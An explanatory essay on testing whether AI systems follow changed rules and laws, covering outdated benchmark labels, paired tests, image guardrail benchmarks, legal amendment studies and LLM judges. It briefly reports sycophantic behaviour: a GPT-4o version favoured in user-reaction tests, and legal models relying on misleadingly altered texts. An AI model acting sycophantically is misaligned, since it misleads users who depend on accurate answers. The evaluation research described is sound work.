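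The team could count outdated citations in its earlier benchmark, NitiBench, because it had stored the text of each section. The larger part of NitiBench has 3,729 questions based on the statutes of 2024. Two years later, 2.3 per cent of its citations were out of date, close to the 20 in 1,000 in the shift example. Some of those amendments probably changed only the wording. In the new benchmark, 331 of the 759 items that relied on amended law involved only wording changes. If the same proportion held for NitiBench, about 1.3 per cent of its citations would involve a changed rule.

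Correcting such labels takes more care than overwriting them, because courts normally judge a past event by the law of its time. If someone worked a nine-and-a-half-hour shift the week before the reform, that shift is still lawful. In a Thai case decided in 2014, a woman claimed a social security payment after her sister's death. She lost because the statute then in force did not include siblings among the heirs. An amendment added them in 2015, so a model that applies today's statute would wrongly award her the payment. NitiBench+ therefore stores the date of every decision and both versions of every cited section.

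### What an average hides

Even when the test labels are correct, the overall score can hide a failure. The outdated classifier scores 98 per cent on the corrected test of 1,000 cases but gets all 20 changed cases wrong. A manager who checked 50 cases at random would have more than a one in three chance of seeing none of those 20.

The average is even less informative when an optimiser produces the real cases. The test contains shifts of many lengths, and only 2 per cent of them are changed cases, so a classifier that gets all of those wrong can still score 98 per cent. But the scheduler fills every shift to exactly ten hours, which makes every shift a changed case, so the same classifier is wrong about every shift the company now plans.

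NitiBench+ shows the effect with real statutes. It gave 13 language models the right sections for each question, once in the version that applied to the case and once in today's version. Three other models graded the answers on the 0-to-10 scale that Thai bar examiners use. On questions that relied on amended law, the average grade was 0.25 points lower with today's version. That average combines a loss of 0.45 points on the 428 questions where an amendment had changed a relevant rule with no loss on the 331 where amendments had changed only the wording.

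Akarajaradwong and colleagues add that citation F1, a common and cheaper measure, hardly registers the problem. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the sections a model cites match those the court relied on. On the questions with a changed rule, it fell by only 0.04, while the grade fell by 0.45 out of 10. These drops are similar as shares of their scales, at 4 and 4.5 per cent. They differ more relative to the models' typical scores with the right text, which were about 0.74 for citations and 3.5 for the grade. By that standard, the citation score fell by about 5 per cent and the grade by about 13. The underlying point is sound, because a section usually keeps its number when its content changes, and a test that checks only section numbers cannot then tell the versions apart.

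These results come from tests on one country's law, using openly available models of moderate size and language models as graders. The losses are also modest. Giving a model any legal text raised its grade by more than replacing the wrong version with the right one did.

In the Australian benchmark, one question is about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. All 28 models got it wrong, and 25 gave the earlier rule. The question is one of 137 that count towards the main score, so a wrong answer lowers a model's score by only 0.7 percentage points. Anyone who chose a model by its total score would not know that nearly all of them gave the same outdated rule.

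### Cases the test never contained

Some changes to the norm leave every gold label correct. When parliament adds a weekly limit of 48 hours, the company's 1,000 single shifts keep their labels under the daily limit, but relabelling them cannot make them test weekly hours. After the court's ruling on waiting time, nobody can relabel the shifts if the test does not record how long workers waited.

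Language changes in this way too. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a British word for ham that has also become a political insult. A benchmark made before the change could contain the word only in its food sense. The paper compares how 20 language models rank on four fixed hate-speech benchmarks with how they rank on two time-sensitive tests.

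One of these tests used Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and scored each year separately. GPT-4o's score for recognising hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022, while its score for harmless posts hardly changed. The other test used 341 pairs of sentences, identical except that the second replaced a word with a newly coined one of the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". A model should give both sentences in a pair the same label, but six of the 20 models changed their answer in more than 10 per cent of pairs.

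If the fixed benchmarks predicted performance on the newer tests, both would rank the models in a similar order. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, ran from −0.28 to −0.15 for the Reddit test and from −0.31 to 0.19 for the new words. Di Bonaventura and colleagues call this a clear misalignment, but all eight of their 90 per cent confidence intervals include zero. With only 20 models, the data are compatible with a weak negative relationship, none, or a modest positive one. The study gives no reason to trust the fixed benchmarks as predictors, but it does not show that they are misleading.

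Comparing posts from different years also cannot isolate changing norms, because the posts may differ in topic and difficulty as well as in language, and Di Bonaventura and colleagues did not try to separate these causes. The test with new words checks whether a model's answer stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. To follow a changed norm, a model must change its answer to the same case, and paired tests examine whether it does.

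### Evidence from the wrong level

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even if its labels are current and it covers every relevant case. For example, no test of the scheduler's plans can detect the warehouse queue that makes drivers work longer than planned.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make a general argument of this kind about language models in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They separate evidence about a trained model, its responses to fixed prompts, its conversations with users, and a whole system at work in an organisation. In their example, two clinics use the same medical model. One passes a doctor's question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Because the model is identical, testing it alone cannot show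 that one clinic's system is safer.

Two trained coders read the papers behind 16 benchmarks to see what they measure. They started with ten alignment benchmarks and one benchmark for automated judges, and later added five more. They scored each from 0 to 2 on eight features of real use, such as whether it tests how a model handles an unclear request. All 16 scored zero on *verification support*, which means testing whether an answer helps the user check it. Only one scored above zero for testing whether users can steer how the model reaches its answer.

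Verification support is especially important when a norm is outdated. If the scheduler printed "lawful under the ten-hour limit" beside each shift, a dispatcher who had read about the reform would spot the mistake. If it printed only "lawful", the dispatcher would have nothing to compare with what they had read.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also tried to show that the missing measurements would make a difference. They collected 180 transcripts from three models under four sets of instructions. With instructions to help the user check the answer, Claude Opus 4.7's average score for verification support rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. Instructions that work for one model may therefore not work for another, so a company that replaces its model has to test the whole system again.

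Critics could object that the sample of benchmarks is small and that the list of features comes from research on human–computer interaction, so the audit was likely to find gaps there. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a different list would produce a different audit. The coders read descriptions of benchmarks and did not observe deployed systems, so the audit shows what the benchmarks leave unmeasured but not how often these gaps cause harm. None of the experiments involved a norm that had changed. Testing at the level of deployment would not correct a shared-source error either. The company could track every driver's hours by satellite and still find nothing wrong if it compared them with an outdated limit of ten.

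A further objection is that companies already test their deployed systems directly. A small interview study gives this some support. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry. The industry participants said they relied on internal tests rather than published benchmarks for their own decisions. These tests drew on user logs, user feedback and *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. One participant described the tests as an ecosystem that constantly adapts.

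Published benchmarks got much less attention. Only one of the five developers regularly updated his, and the others had no plans to. They mentioned the cost and the lack of any reward, and one had lost the incentive because he never learned whether anyone used his benchmark. When asked specifically about concepts whose meaning changes over time, the participants agreed that this happens but were more worried about test questions leaking into training data and *saturation*, where all models score so highly that a test no longer separates them.

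Keeping the questions secret is the usual defence against leaks, but it does not keep the labels current and may make outdated ones harder to find. The rheumatic fever question was one of the 30 that Epstein had published. Outsiders cannot check the labels on the other 112.

Five people recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media cannot represent a whole industry, and they were describing their own practice. Companies rarely publish their internal tests, so the interviews also can't establish that those tests catch outdated norms. User feedback helps only if users object, and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did better in OpenAI's tests of user reactions. The delivery company's customers would probably be pleased with ten-hour shifts, since their parcels arrive on time.

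### Is a fixed test still needed?

The best argument for leaving an old benchmark alone is that changing it makes comparisons harder. If the company's classifier scored 97 per cent last year and 98 per cent this year, and somebody revised the labels in between, the rise could come from the classifier or from the labels. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) treats an updated benchmark as a new target and restarts its statistical comparison of models with each version, discarding the evidence gathered so far. In the paper's experiments, the restarted comparison was at first worse at detecting real differences between models than one that kept the original benchmark, but it eventually did better because the updates had added questions.

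Revisions can also introduce faults. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) discusses Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents that needed repairs after release despite earlier human review and automated auditing. Some of the proposed repairs addressed the defect, but others only loosened the scoring until the symptom went away. A maintainer under pressure to make a benchmark fair could therefore make it too lenient.

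A fixed test gives a meaningful comparison over time only if what it measures still matters. RuleArena Tax, one of the benchmarks that Xiao and Cai audited, left out an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero at one step of a tax form. Restoring the instruction changed 27 of 300 reference answers and narrowed the gap between two models from 14 cases to four. The original test compared the models consistently, but much of the difference it found came from the benchmark's mistake.

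Keeping both versions of a benchmark avoids most of the conflict. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) recommends giving each version its own permanent identifier, so that nobody compares scores from different versions by accident. According to Xiao and Cai, researchers can rescore stored answers under both versions if only a label or the scoring program was wrong, but they have to run the models again if the question or the supplied policy has changed. Epstein rescored the answers to the rheumatic fever question for all 28 models without running any of them again, but rescoring could not fix the results obtained with the 2017 text.

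The delivery company can use the 980 unaffected shifts as the fixed test. Their labels are the same before and after the reform, so scores on them can be compared from year to year, and the company can report the 20 changed cases separately. To do this, it needs a record of the answer to every case, not just the total. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing such records and notes that outdated references make individual test items unreliable. The company also needs somebody to identify the affected cases. This takes a few minutes when a threshold changes, but after the court's ruling on waiting time, somebody would have to go back to the depot's records.

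The old labels on those 20 shifts can still help test whether a classifier applies the new legal limit. A classifier that applies it correctly must disagree with all 20 labels and score exactly 98 per cent on the old test, so a score of 100 per cent shows that the classifier is not applying the new limit.

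## Which tests show whether a system follows a changed norm?

The most direct method is a *paired test*, which keeps the case fixed and changes only the rule, so that the correct answer changes. For example, a tester could give the delivery company's classifier a shift of nine and a half hours twice, once with a ten-hour limit and once with a nine-hour limit. The classifier passes only if it labels the shift "lawful" under the ten-hour limit and "unlawful" under the nine-hour limit.

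### How a paired test works

The tester builds a pair by writing down the facts of a case and finding two rules that lead to opposite answers. The tester works out both answers from the rules before running the system, so that its output cannot influence them. The system then judges the case under each rule in a separate session, with the rest of the input identical. The pair counts as a success only if the system gets both answers right.

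This strict scoring is necessary because a system can get one answer in every pair right without using the rule. Suppose the classifier has learned from old records that shifts of this length are lawful. It answers "lawful" both times, so it gets 50 per cent of the answers right but none of the pairs. A classifier that flips a coin has the same accuracy but gets about 25 per cent of the pairs right, so the pair score can distinguish guessing from giving the same answer every time.

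A classifier could still pass the test by switching its answer whenever the wording of the rule changes. The tester therefore needs control cases in which the rule changes but the correct answer does not, such as an eight-hour shift that is lawful under either limit.

Choosing controls takes some legal knowledge, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. In the Thai benchmark NitiBench+, one amendment replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in a rule on dividing property after divorce. The couple still split the property equally, so the answer stays the same. Akarajaradwong and colleagues contrast this with an amendment to a bankruptcy rule that protects people who bought property from the debtor in good faith. That amendment changed only a cross-reference, but it removed the protection from one class of buyers and reversed the answer.

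Some tests with a similar name vary the facts instead of the norm. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) checks whether a legal model changes its prediction when a relevant fact changes and keeps it when an irrelevant one does. A classifier with an outdated rule can pass this test. For example, it could correctly distinguish an eight-hour shift from an eleven-hour one while applying an outdated ten-hour limit to both.

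### PolicyShiftBench

The largest paired test of this kind is for image *guardrails*, programs that decide whether an image may appear on a platform. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PolicyShiftBench, which has 2,000 test instances but only 265 images. Each image appears with 7.55 different prompts on average, and for 262 of the images the correct answer is "pass" under some policies and "block" under others.

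The benchmark covers seven categories of risk, including nudity, violence, regulated goods and private information. Combining these with settings such as a family website, a medical archive or a news organisation gives 28 policies. Each prompt contains seven policies, one per category, and the guardrail must block the image if any of them forbids it. The guardrail should block the image in half of the 2,000 instances.

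A program computes the labels in two stages. First, three AI models answer factual questions about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a combat sport, and a majority vote settles any disagreement. The models do not judge whether the image breaks a policy. The program then applies each policy as a logical rule to the recorded facts. The violence policy for general social media blocks real graphic violence unless the image shows a combat sport or is a news or historical record. The policy for schools blocks all combat sports. A photograph of a bloody boxing match therefore passes under the first policy and fails under the second because the rules differ, even though the recorded facts are the same.

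If a platform revises a policy, its staff can rewrite the rule and recompute every label without looking at the images again. They can't do this if the new rule depends on an attribute that nobody recorded, as with the drivers' waiting time.

The labels can also be wrong if the attributes are wrong. All three models agreed on 97.5 per cent of 475,569 attribute decisions, but models can agree because they share a mistake. A human audit rated 95 per cent of the data it examined as acceptable.

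#### The Policy Shift Score

To measure whether guardrails follow the policy, Song and colleagues group the prompts that share an image and a risk category. Within each group, they pair every "block" prompt with every "pass" prompt and count a pair as correct only if the guardrail gets both prompts right. The Policy Shift Score is the average share of correct pairs across all groups.

Suppose a group has *B* prompts that call for a block and *P* that call for a pass, and the guardrail gets *b* and *p* of them right. It then gets *bp* of the *BP* pairs right, so the group's score is

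(*b*/*B*) × (*p*/*P*)

A guardrail that blocks two of the three cases it should block and passes one of the two it should pass scores 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, although its accuracy is 3/5. A guardrail that always gives the same answer scores zero, because it gets either every case it should block or every case it should pass wrong.

The more usual measure, F1, gives such a guardrail a much higher score. It combines *precision*, the share of blocked images that should have been blocked, with *recall*, the share of images needing to be blocked that actually were. A guardrail that blocked everything in this benchmark would have a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, giving an F1 of 66.7.

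| Guardrail | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking everything (calculated) | 50.0 | 66.7 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6 | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | not reported |

GuardReasoner-VL-7B, a model built for this work, has almost the same F1 as GPT-5.4, but its Policy Shift Score is 10.5, less than a quarter of GPT-5.4's. A coin flip would score about 25 if only the choice between "pass" and "block" counted, so GuardReasoner's score suggests that it usually gives an image the same verdict whatever the policy. None of the six specialised guardrails that Song and colleagues tested for comparison scored higher. Gemini has a much higher F1, at 70.6, but this is only four points more than a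 guardrail would get by blocking everything.

Larger models scored higher but did not solve the problem. Qwen2.5-VL scored 4.8 with 7 billion parameters and 27.4 with 72 billion. Letting a different Qwen model reason before answering raised its score from 18.6 to 29.8, but someone uploading a photograph would wait much longer, because the average time per decision rose from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds.

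People matched the computed labels 89.0 per cent of the time, with an F1 of 90.1. There is no Policy Shift Score for them, so they can't be compared directly with the guardrails on the most relevant measure, but a rough estimate is possible. If the prompts came in simple pairs and each mistake fell in a different pair, 11 mistakes per 100 prompts would leave 39 of 50 pairs, or 78 per cent, correct. That would still be better than the 72.1 of PolicyShiftGuard-7B, the guardrail that Song and colleagues trained on such pairs.

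PolicyShiftGuard's results also show why a test needs unfamiliar rules. Its accuracy was 86.3 per cent on policies it had met in training and 69.9 per cent on 12 it had not, although its Policy Shift Score fell only from 73.8 to 70.4. OpenAI and Google have since released successors to the general-purpose models tested, so those models' scores reflect early 2026 rather than what the best models can do now. The policies are mostly in English and more neatly structured than many real laws.

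#### Following whatever rule the prompt contains

Every PolicyShiftBench prompt includes the policy that the guardrail has to apply. A high score therefore means that a system will follow a revised rule it is given, not that it would have found the revision by itself.

A perfect pair score also doesn't mean that the system would reject a false rule. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave language models legal texts with misleading alterations, such as a changed effective date. The instructions allowed the models to disregard any text that seemed misleading, but they tended to rely on it anyway, and larger models were more susceptible. If a clerk at the delivery company typed "nineteen hours" instead of "nine", a classifier with a perfect pair score would approve almost any shift.

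### Which amendments do models miss?

Lowering a number is only one way to change a norm. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 31 types of statutory change to test five systems that predict the outcome of court cases. It divides a statute into six parts: the actor, the act, the person or thing acted on, the circumstances, the actor's state of mind, and the sentence. An amendment can widen or narrow the scope of a part, add or remove a condition, or alter the sentence.

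One invented example is the rule "an employer who knowingly makes a driver work for more than ten hours must pay a fine of up to £5,000". Parliament could extend it to agencies, delete "knowingly" or double the maximum fine. Each amendment affects different cases, and a model might apply one correctly and miss another.

No court has yet applied a new statute, so testers have no decisions to use as gold labels. Han and colleagues instead use *metamorphic testing*, which checks how two outputs relate to each other. For example, if the maximum fine doubles, the predicted punishment should change in line with it. If the amendment concerns agencies and the defendant is an ordinary employer, the prediction should stay the same. The tests edit the facts of a case as well as the statute, so a correct answer is somewhat weaker evidence that the model has read the new rule than if only the rule changed.

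The models were reliable when the outcome should have stayed the same and struggled when it should have changed. A model that ignored every amendment would produce this pattern. The large language models adapted better than the others only when the sentence had changed. All the models did better when an amendment stated the change explicitly than when it implied the same change in other words, so Han and colleagues suspected the models were matching keywords. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) describes the failure as a return to outdated legal concepts from the training data.

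For the delivery company, the nine-hour limit is probably one of the easier changes, since the new statute contains a new number. The court's ruling on waiting time is harder because it widens the scope of "working time" without changing the statute's wording. Testing only the nine-hour limit would show little about whether the classifier could handle the ruling.

Another way to make sure a model reads the rule instead of answering from memory is to use a rule it cannot have seen before. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on environmental law, presents the same facts with the original provision and with a version that GPT-5.5 has altered, for example by changing the range of possible fines.

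#### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on statutory amendments made after their training. Without access to outside sources, ChatGPT-5.1 got the outcome right about 40 per cent of the time, but its legal reasoning was never correct. Many of the questions had only two answers, such as "lawful" and "unlawful", so guessing would have got about half of those right. The models usually applied the old provision and rarely expressed doubt.

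Paired scoring would remove most of these lucky answers. Requiring the system to state which rule it applied also helps, because a correct verdict can rest on poor reasoning. In the Thai experiments, giving models the version of an amended law that applied to the case, instead of the current version, raised their agreement with the court's verdict by only 1.6 percentage points. Among the answers that agreed with the court, the grade, which also reflects reasoning, rose by 0.29 points out of 10. For repealed laws, the gains were larger, at 4.5 percentage points and 0.95 points.

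### Cases from before and after a change

Paired tests require somebody to write rules and work out answers. It takes less work to collect real decisions from different periods and test whether a model trained on one period works on another. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) did this with 428,000 Ukrainian court decisions. The models had to predict whether the court granted a claim in full, granted it in part or dismissed it.

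Ovcharov divided the decisions into the years before the war, the years from the annexation of Crimea to 2021, and the years since the full-scale invasion. Training a model on each period and testing it on all three gives a 3×3 matrix. These are the results for XLM-R Base, one of four language models in the study, as F1 averaged over the three outcomes:

| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
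|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |

The model trained on the earliest decisions lost 20.3 points when applied to the latest ones. A larger version of the same model lost 27.2 points, the biggest drop in the study.

The latest decisions are harder to predict even for the model trained on them, which scores 60.3. So about seven points of the 20.3-point drop reflect harder cases (67.2 − 60.3), and about 13 reflect training on the wrong period (60.3 − 46.9). Reading down a column of the matrix is safer than reading along a row, because a column compares models on the same test.

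There was no loss in the other direction, as the model trained on the latest decisions did slightly better on the earliest decisions than the model trained on those earliest decisions. Ovcharov suggests that legal language is additive, since new statutes usually join older ones without abolishing them. A classifier could still fail on older cases when a new rule replaces an old one. If the delivery company trained its classifier only on shifts after the reform, the classifier would wrongly mark earlier shifts of nine and a half hours as unlawful.

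The matrix cannot show that changes in the law caused the losses, because the war also closed courts, altered procedures and brought different disputes. Ovcharov mentions new crimes such as collaboration with the enemy, but these can hardly explain the results, because the decisions come from civil and commercial cases. The language models were also weak, since a much simpler method based on word frequencies beat all of them within each period. That method lost a similar 27.9 points over time. Small differences in scores mean little, because the paper reports two sets of within-period scores that differ by up to three points.

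#### Ten questions on an Indian amendment

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, focused on a single reform to Indian contract law. Courts can order *specific performance*, which means making someone carry out a contract instead of paying compensation. This was at the judge's discretion until a 2018 amendment made it the normal remedy, with some exceptions. The researchers wrote 60 short cases, ten of them on the amendment and related developments, and put them to three consumer AI services in early 2026.

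On the 20 cases about forming a contract, where the law is long settled, the services got between 80 and 100 per cent right. On the ten cases about the amendment, ChatGPT got 70 per cent, Perplexity 60 per cent and Meta AI 50 per cent. Meta AI was also the most overconfident. Across all 60 cases, 31.7 per cent of its answers were wrong but rated nine or ten out of ten for confidence, compared with 15.0 per cent for Perplexity and 6.7 per cent for ChatGPT.

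The best service answered only two more of the ten questions correctly than the worst. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap widely, from about 19 to 81 per cent for five correct answers out of ten and from about 35 to 93 per cent for seven. The audit gives a reason to investigate further but is too small to rank the services on the amendment.

A larger problem with the design is that the questions about settled law and those about the amendment concern different cases, and the amendment questions may simply be harder. Some of them depend on whether the amendment applies to contracts signed before it, which is unresolved. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it did not, then recalled that judgment in 2024. John and colleagues wanted the services to acknowledge the uncertainty but told them to give a definite verdict. A paired version would give each service the same contract dispute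 twice, once with the old text of the statute and once with the new, and leave out disputes that depend on unsettled law.

John and colleagues suspect that the many judgments from before 2018 outweigh the amendment in the models' training data, but they could not inspect the data to check.

#### Applying the new rule too early

Evidence from Korea suggests the opposite. In *CALRK-Bench*, Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) gave models descriptions of a decided case and a later change in the law, and asked them to choose the dates on which a court would reach the same conclusion. Each of the 100 questions had four options, so guessing would get 25 per cent right.

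GPT-5 with minimal reasoning chose correctly 60 per cent of the time when the decision followed the new norm, but only 5.3 per cent of the time when it followed the old one. The wrong options all described dates on which the other norm applied, so the model nearly always applied the new law to old cases. With a little more reasoning, its score on the old cases rose to 42.7 per cent.

A system can fail by continuing to apply an old rule or by applying a new one to events that preceded it. A test with only recent cases would miss the second mistake.

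### Relabelling one set of cases

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has a method that falls between a paired test and an ordinary benchmark. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a "golden set" of content that the company's most highly trained specialists have labelled. When a content policy changes, the specialists relabel the same items under the new policy, and the company keeps both sets of labels.

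Comparing the two sets of labels gives the "policy delta", the number of items that moved from allowed to forbidden or the reverse. The policy's writers can use it to see what the policy will do before anyone enforces it. If they meant to tighten one narrow rule but a third of the items changed label, they probably wrote something broader than they intended.

The company then measures all enforcers of the policy, including human reviewers and language models, against the new labels only. It ties each label to a fixed version of the policy and runs two further checks during normal operation. One tests whether the language model handles new trends, using newly added content. The other repeats an old test with the same model, instructions and data. If the score changes, the fault must be in the software, because nothing else has changed.

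Tian and colleagues consider the overall score on the new labels enough to detect a system that has got worse at rules still in force. That may be too optimistic when few labels change. In the earlier example of 1,000 shifts, a classifier that missed the reform completely still scored 98 per cent on the corrected labels. Pinterest already knows which items changed, so it could report the score on those items separately and get most of the benefits of a paired test without running its models twice.

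Unlike benchmarks such as PolicyShiftBench, relabelling works for systems that cannot read a rule, like a classifier trained on examples, because the company changes only the expected answers. But specialists have to look at every item again, and their time is expensive.

### Can one model check another for outdated rules?

Many companies use a second language model, an *LLM judge*, to check the answers of the first. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studies whether such judges notice when an answer cites a document that is no longer in force. The study uses RFCs, the internet's numbered technical standards, because an official index records which RFC replaced which.

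For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer that wrongly cited the old document after its replacement. They matched it with three correct answers:

- One cites the new document.
- One cites the old document, but for a date before the replacement.
- One cites an older document that a newer one has updated without replacing.

A judge that flagged every old document would catch all the errors but also flag two of the three correct answers. These controls were useful in a pilot study, where one model flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date.

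The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. In some runs they also saw a line from an amendment record that gave the cited document's status. When the record was correct, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, and a few lines of code that looked up the record would have caught all 48.

Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The judges could still have worked out the truth from the documents in front of them.

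| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

*Errors caught, out of the 24 whose replacement was missing from the record.*

Every judge did worse with the record than without it. Replacing "in force" with the accurate "no replacement recorded" hardly helped. A second random set of deletions gave the same pattern, but Shah and colleagues decline to rank the judges because the test had so few items.

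After a warning, three of the judges recovered most of the detections they had lost, but false alarms also returned. Gemini, for example, had stopped flagging documents that were merely updated when it was given the record. After the warning, it flagged six of the 48, the same number as without the record. It seems to have switched from relying on the record to ignoring it, without weighing one source against the other.

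It is also uncertain whether the judges understood replacement when they worked from the documents alone. Every updated document they wrongly flagged had nearly the same title as the newer one. Gemma caught only two of the 15 cases in which the replacement had a different title from the original. A new working-time statute may well have a different name from the old one.

A company with an incomplete register of laws may be safest keeping the two checks separate. Ordinary code can search the register while the judge reads only the documents, and a person can examine the cases where they disagree. On these data, Gemini without the record would have reported 29 replacements that were not in the incomplete register, of which 23 were real.

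### A test plan for the nine-hour limit

Suppose the new limit applies to every shift that starts on or after 1 March. The company can combine these methods into a test of its shift classifier. It shows the classifier the same shifts with two dates, the last day of February and the first of March:

| Shift | 28 February | 1 March | Likely cause of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 h | lawful | lawful | the classifier has become too strict |
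| 9 h | lawful | lawful | it treats "at most nine" as "less than nine" |
| 9 h 1 min | lawful | unlawful | it rounds to the nearest quarter of an hour |
| 9 h 30 min | lawful | unlawful | it ignores the date or the new rule |
| 10 h | lawful | unlawful | it still applies the old limit |
| 10 h 1 min | unlawful | unlawful | it rounds, or no longer enforces any limit |

The correct answers for shifts of eight hours, nine hours, and ten hours and one minute stay the same, so these cases show whether the update has broken something that worked. The correct answers for the other three change, so each case counts only if the system's answers for both dates are right. The cases within a minute of a limit catch mistakes that a random sample would probably miss. The ten-hour shift matters most because the scheduler fills every shift to exactly ten hours.

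Each label needs the date of the shift, the version of the statute that applied and the name of whoever worked out the answer. The correct label for a nine-and-a-half-hour shift depends on its date. Recording the version lets the company find every label that depends on a provision when parliament amends it again. A shift that starts at ten in the evening on 28 February and ends after midnight falls under the old version, because the amendment covers a shift that "starts on or after" 1 March. If the statute had said only "from 1 March", it would be unclear which version applied, and the company should mark the label as unsettled and consult a lawyer.

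If the classifier reads the rule as text, the tester can add a test with an invented limit of eight hours and 20 minutes. A classifier that has only learned the number nine from news reports will fail it. The tester should also state the real limit in several ways, such as "540 minutes" or "one hour less than before", because the models in LawShift did worse with implicit changes. These rewordings should not change any of the classifier's answers.

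The number of test cases needed depends on how the classifier works. If it is a line of code that compares two numbers, the six shifts in the table are nearly enough. A learned classifier needs many more because it can fail on unexpected inputs. If it gets all of *n* randomly chosen pairs right, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the classifier's error rate on such pairs is below roughly 3/*n*. After 20 correct pairs, the error rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, and lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300.

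The scheduler needs a separate test because it produces plans rather than verdicts. The tester runs it on the same night's parcels, once with each date, and checks that the longest shift falls from ten hours to nine. The night has to be busy, because on a quiet one the scheduler might plan no shift over nine hours and pass with the old limit still in place. The program that checks the plans must take its limit from the dated statute, not from the scheduler's settings, or it will reproduce any error in those settings.

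All of this can happen in February, before any unlawful shift, as long as someone at the company knows about the reform. The plan cannot find a change that nobody has written down, because the tester had to know the new answers to fill in the column for 1 March. If drivers and their managers gradually came to regard nine hours as too long in a heatwave, but no law, contract or company policy yet reflected this, the tester would have only the old rule and no new one to pair with it.

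## How can the assumptions behind a constraint be checked while a system runs?

A domain assumption such as "drivers work no longer than planned" depends partly on events that have not happened yet, so the delivery company has to keep checking it while the scheduler runs. In February, the company can find out whether its classifier and scheduler will follow the nine-hour limit in March, but not whether drivers will queue at the warehouse in June.

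Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed *requirements monitoring* in 1995. It adds code to a running system to collect the information people need to judge how well the system meets its requirements. Engineers already took measurements of this kind to make programs faster. Fickas and Feather wanted them for business systems that run for years, partly to warn the people in charge when the environment no longer matches what the designers assumed.

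The scheduler's nightly check compares the plan with the limit. A requirements monitor would compare the limit with the hours drivers actually work, which the company could calculate from the times they pass the depot gate. These records would show when a warehouse queue makes drivers finish late, which the nightly check misses.

### When every step succeeds and the goal is missed

Records like these can also help locate the assumption that failed. Ali, Dalpiaz and colleagues, in *Requirements Evolution*, use the example of a shopping mall whose managers want customers to go to the cash desk shortly before closing time. An analyst plans for the mall's software to tell customers to leave and then show them the way on their handheld computers. The analyst assumes that customers who get both messages will go. If many get both and carry on shopping, the assumption is false, and the designers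 might add a reminder. If many leave on time without directions, the directions are unnecessary.

The software can make some repairs itself. For example, if it can guide customers with either a map or spoken instructions, it counts how often each method works in each set of circumstances and starts to use the better one more often. Larger changes, such as adding a step, go to the designers. The same division would suit the delivery company. Its scheduler could choose between two ways of estimating loading time, but if drivers regularly finish late although every plan is lawful, a person has to work out why.

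Ali and colleagues also list an assumption that affects the monitor itself, namely that the state it observes means the requirement has been met. A shopper may examine an advertised product without being interested in it, and a driver who passes the gate at five may still have an hour of paperwork to do at home.

### Verifying the program and monitoring its surroundings

Engineers can often prove in advance that a component works correctly if its surroundings behave as expected. In an *assume-guarantee contract*, A is the assumption about the surroundings and G is what the component guarantees in return. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, propose verifying the guarantee before deployment and monitoring the assumption afterwards. The aim is a component that satisfies

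(A ⇒ G) ∧ (¬A ⇒ alarm)

so that either the surroundings are as expected and the result is right, or somebody gets an alarm.

Their example is a program that calculates the distance travelled from a list of GPS readings. Each reading is on its own line and consists of a time, a latitude and a longitude. The monitor checks that times never go backwards and that coordinates are within the possible range, but it receives the numbers only after a standard software library has processed them. What it can detect depends on how the program uses that library:

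| Change in the input | Program reads number by number | Program reads line by line |
|---|---|---|
| A new sensor adds altitude | wrong result, probably with a stream of alarms | correct result |
| The line breaks disappear | correct result | wrong result, no alarm |

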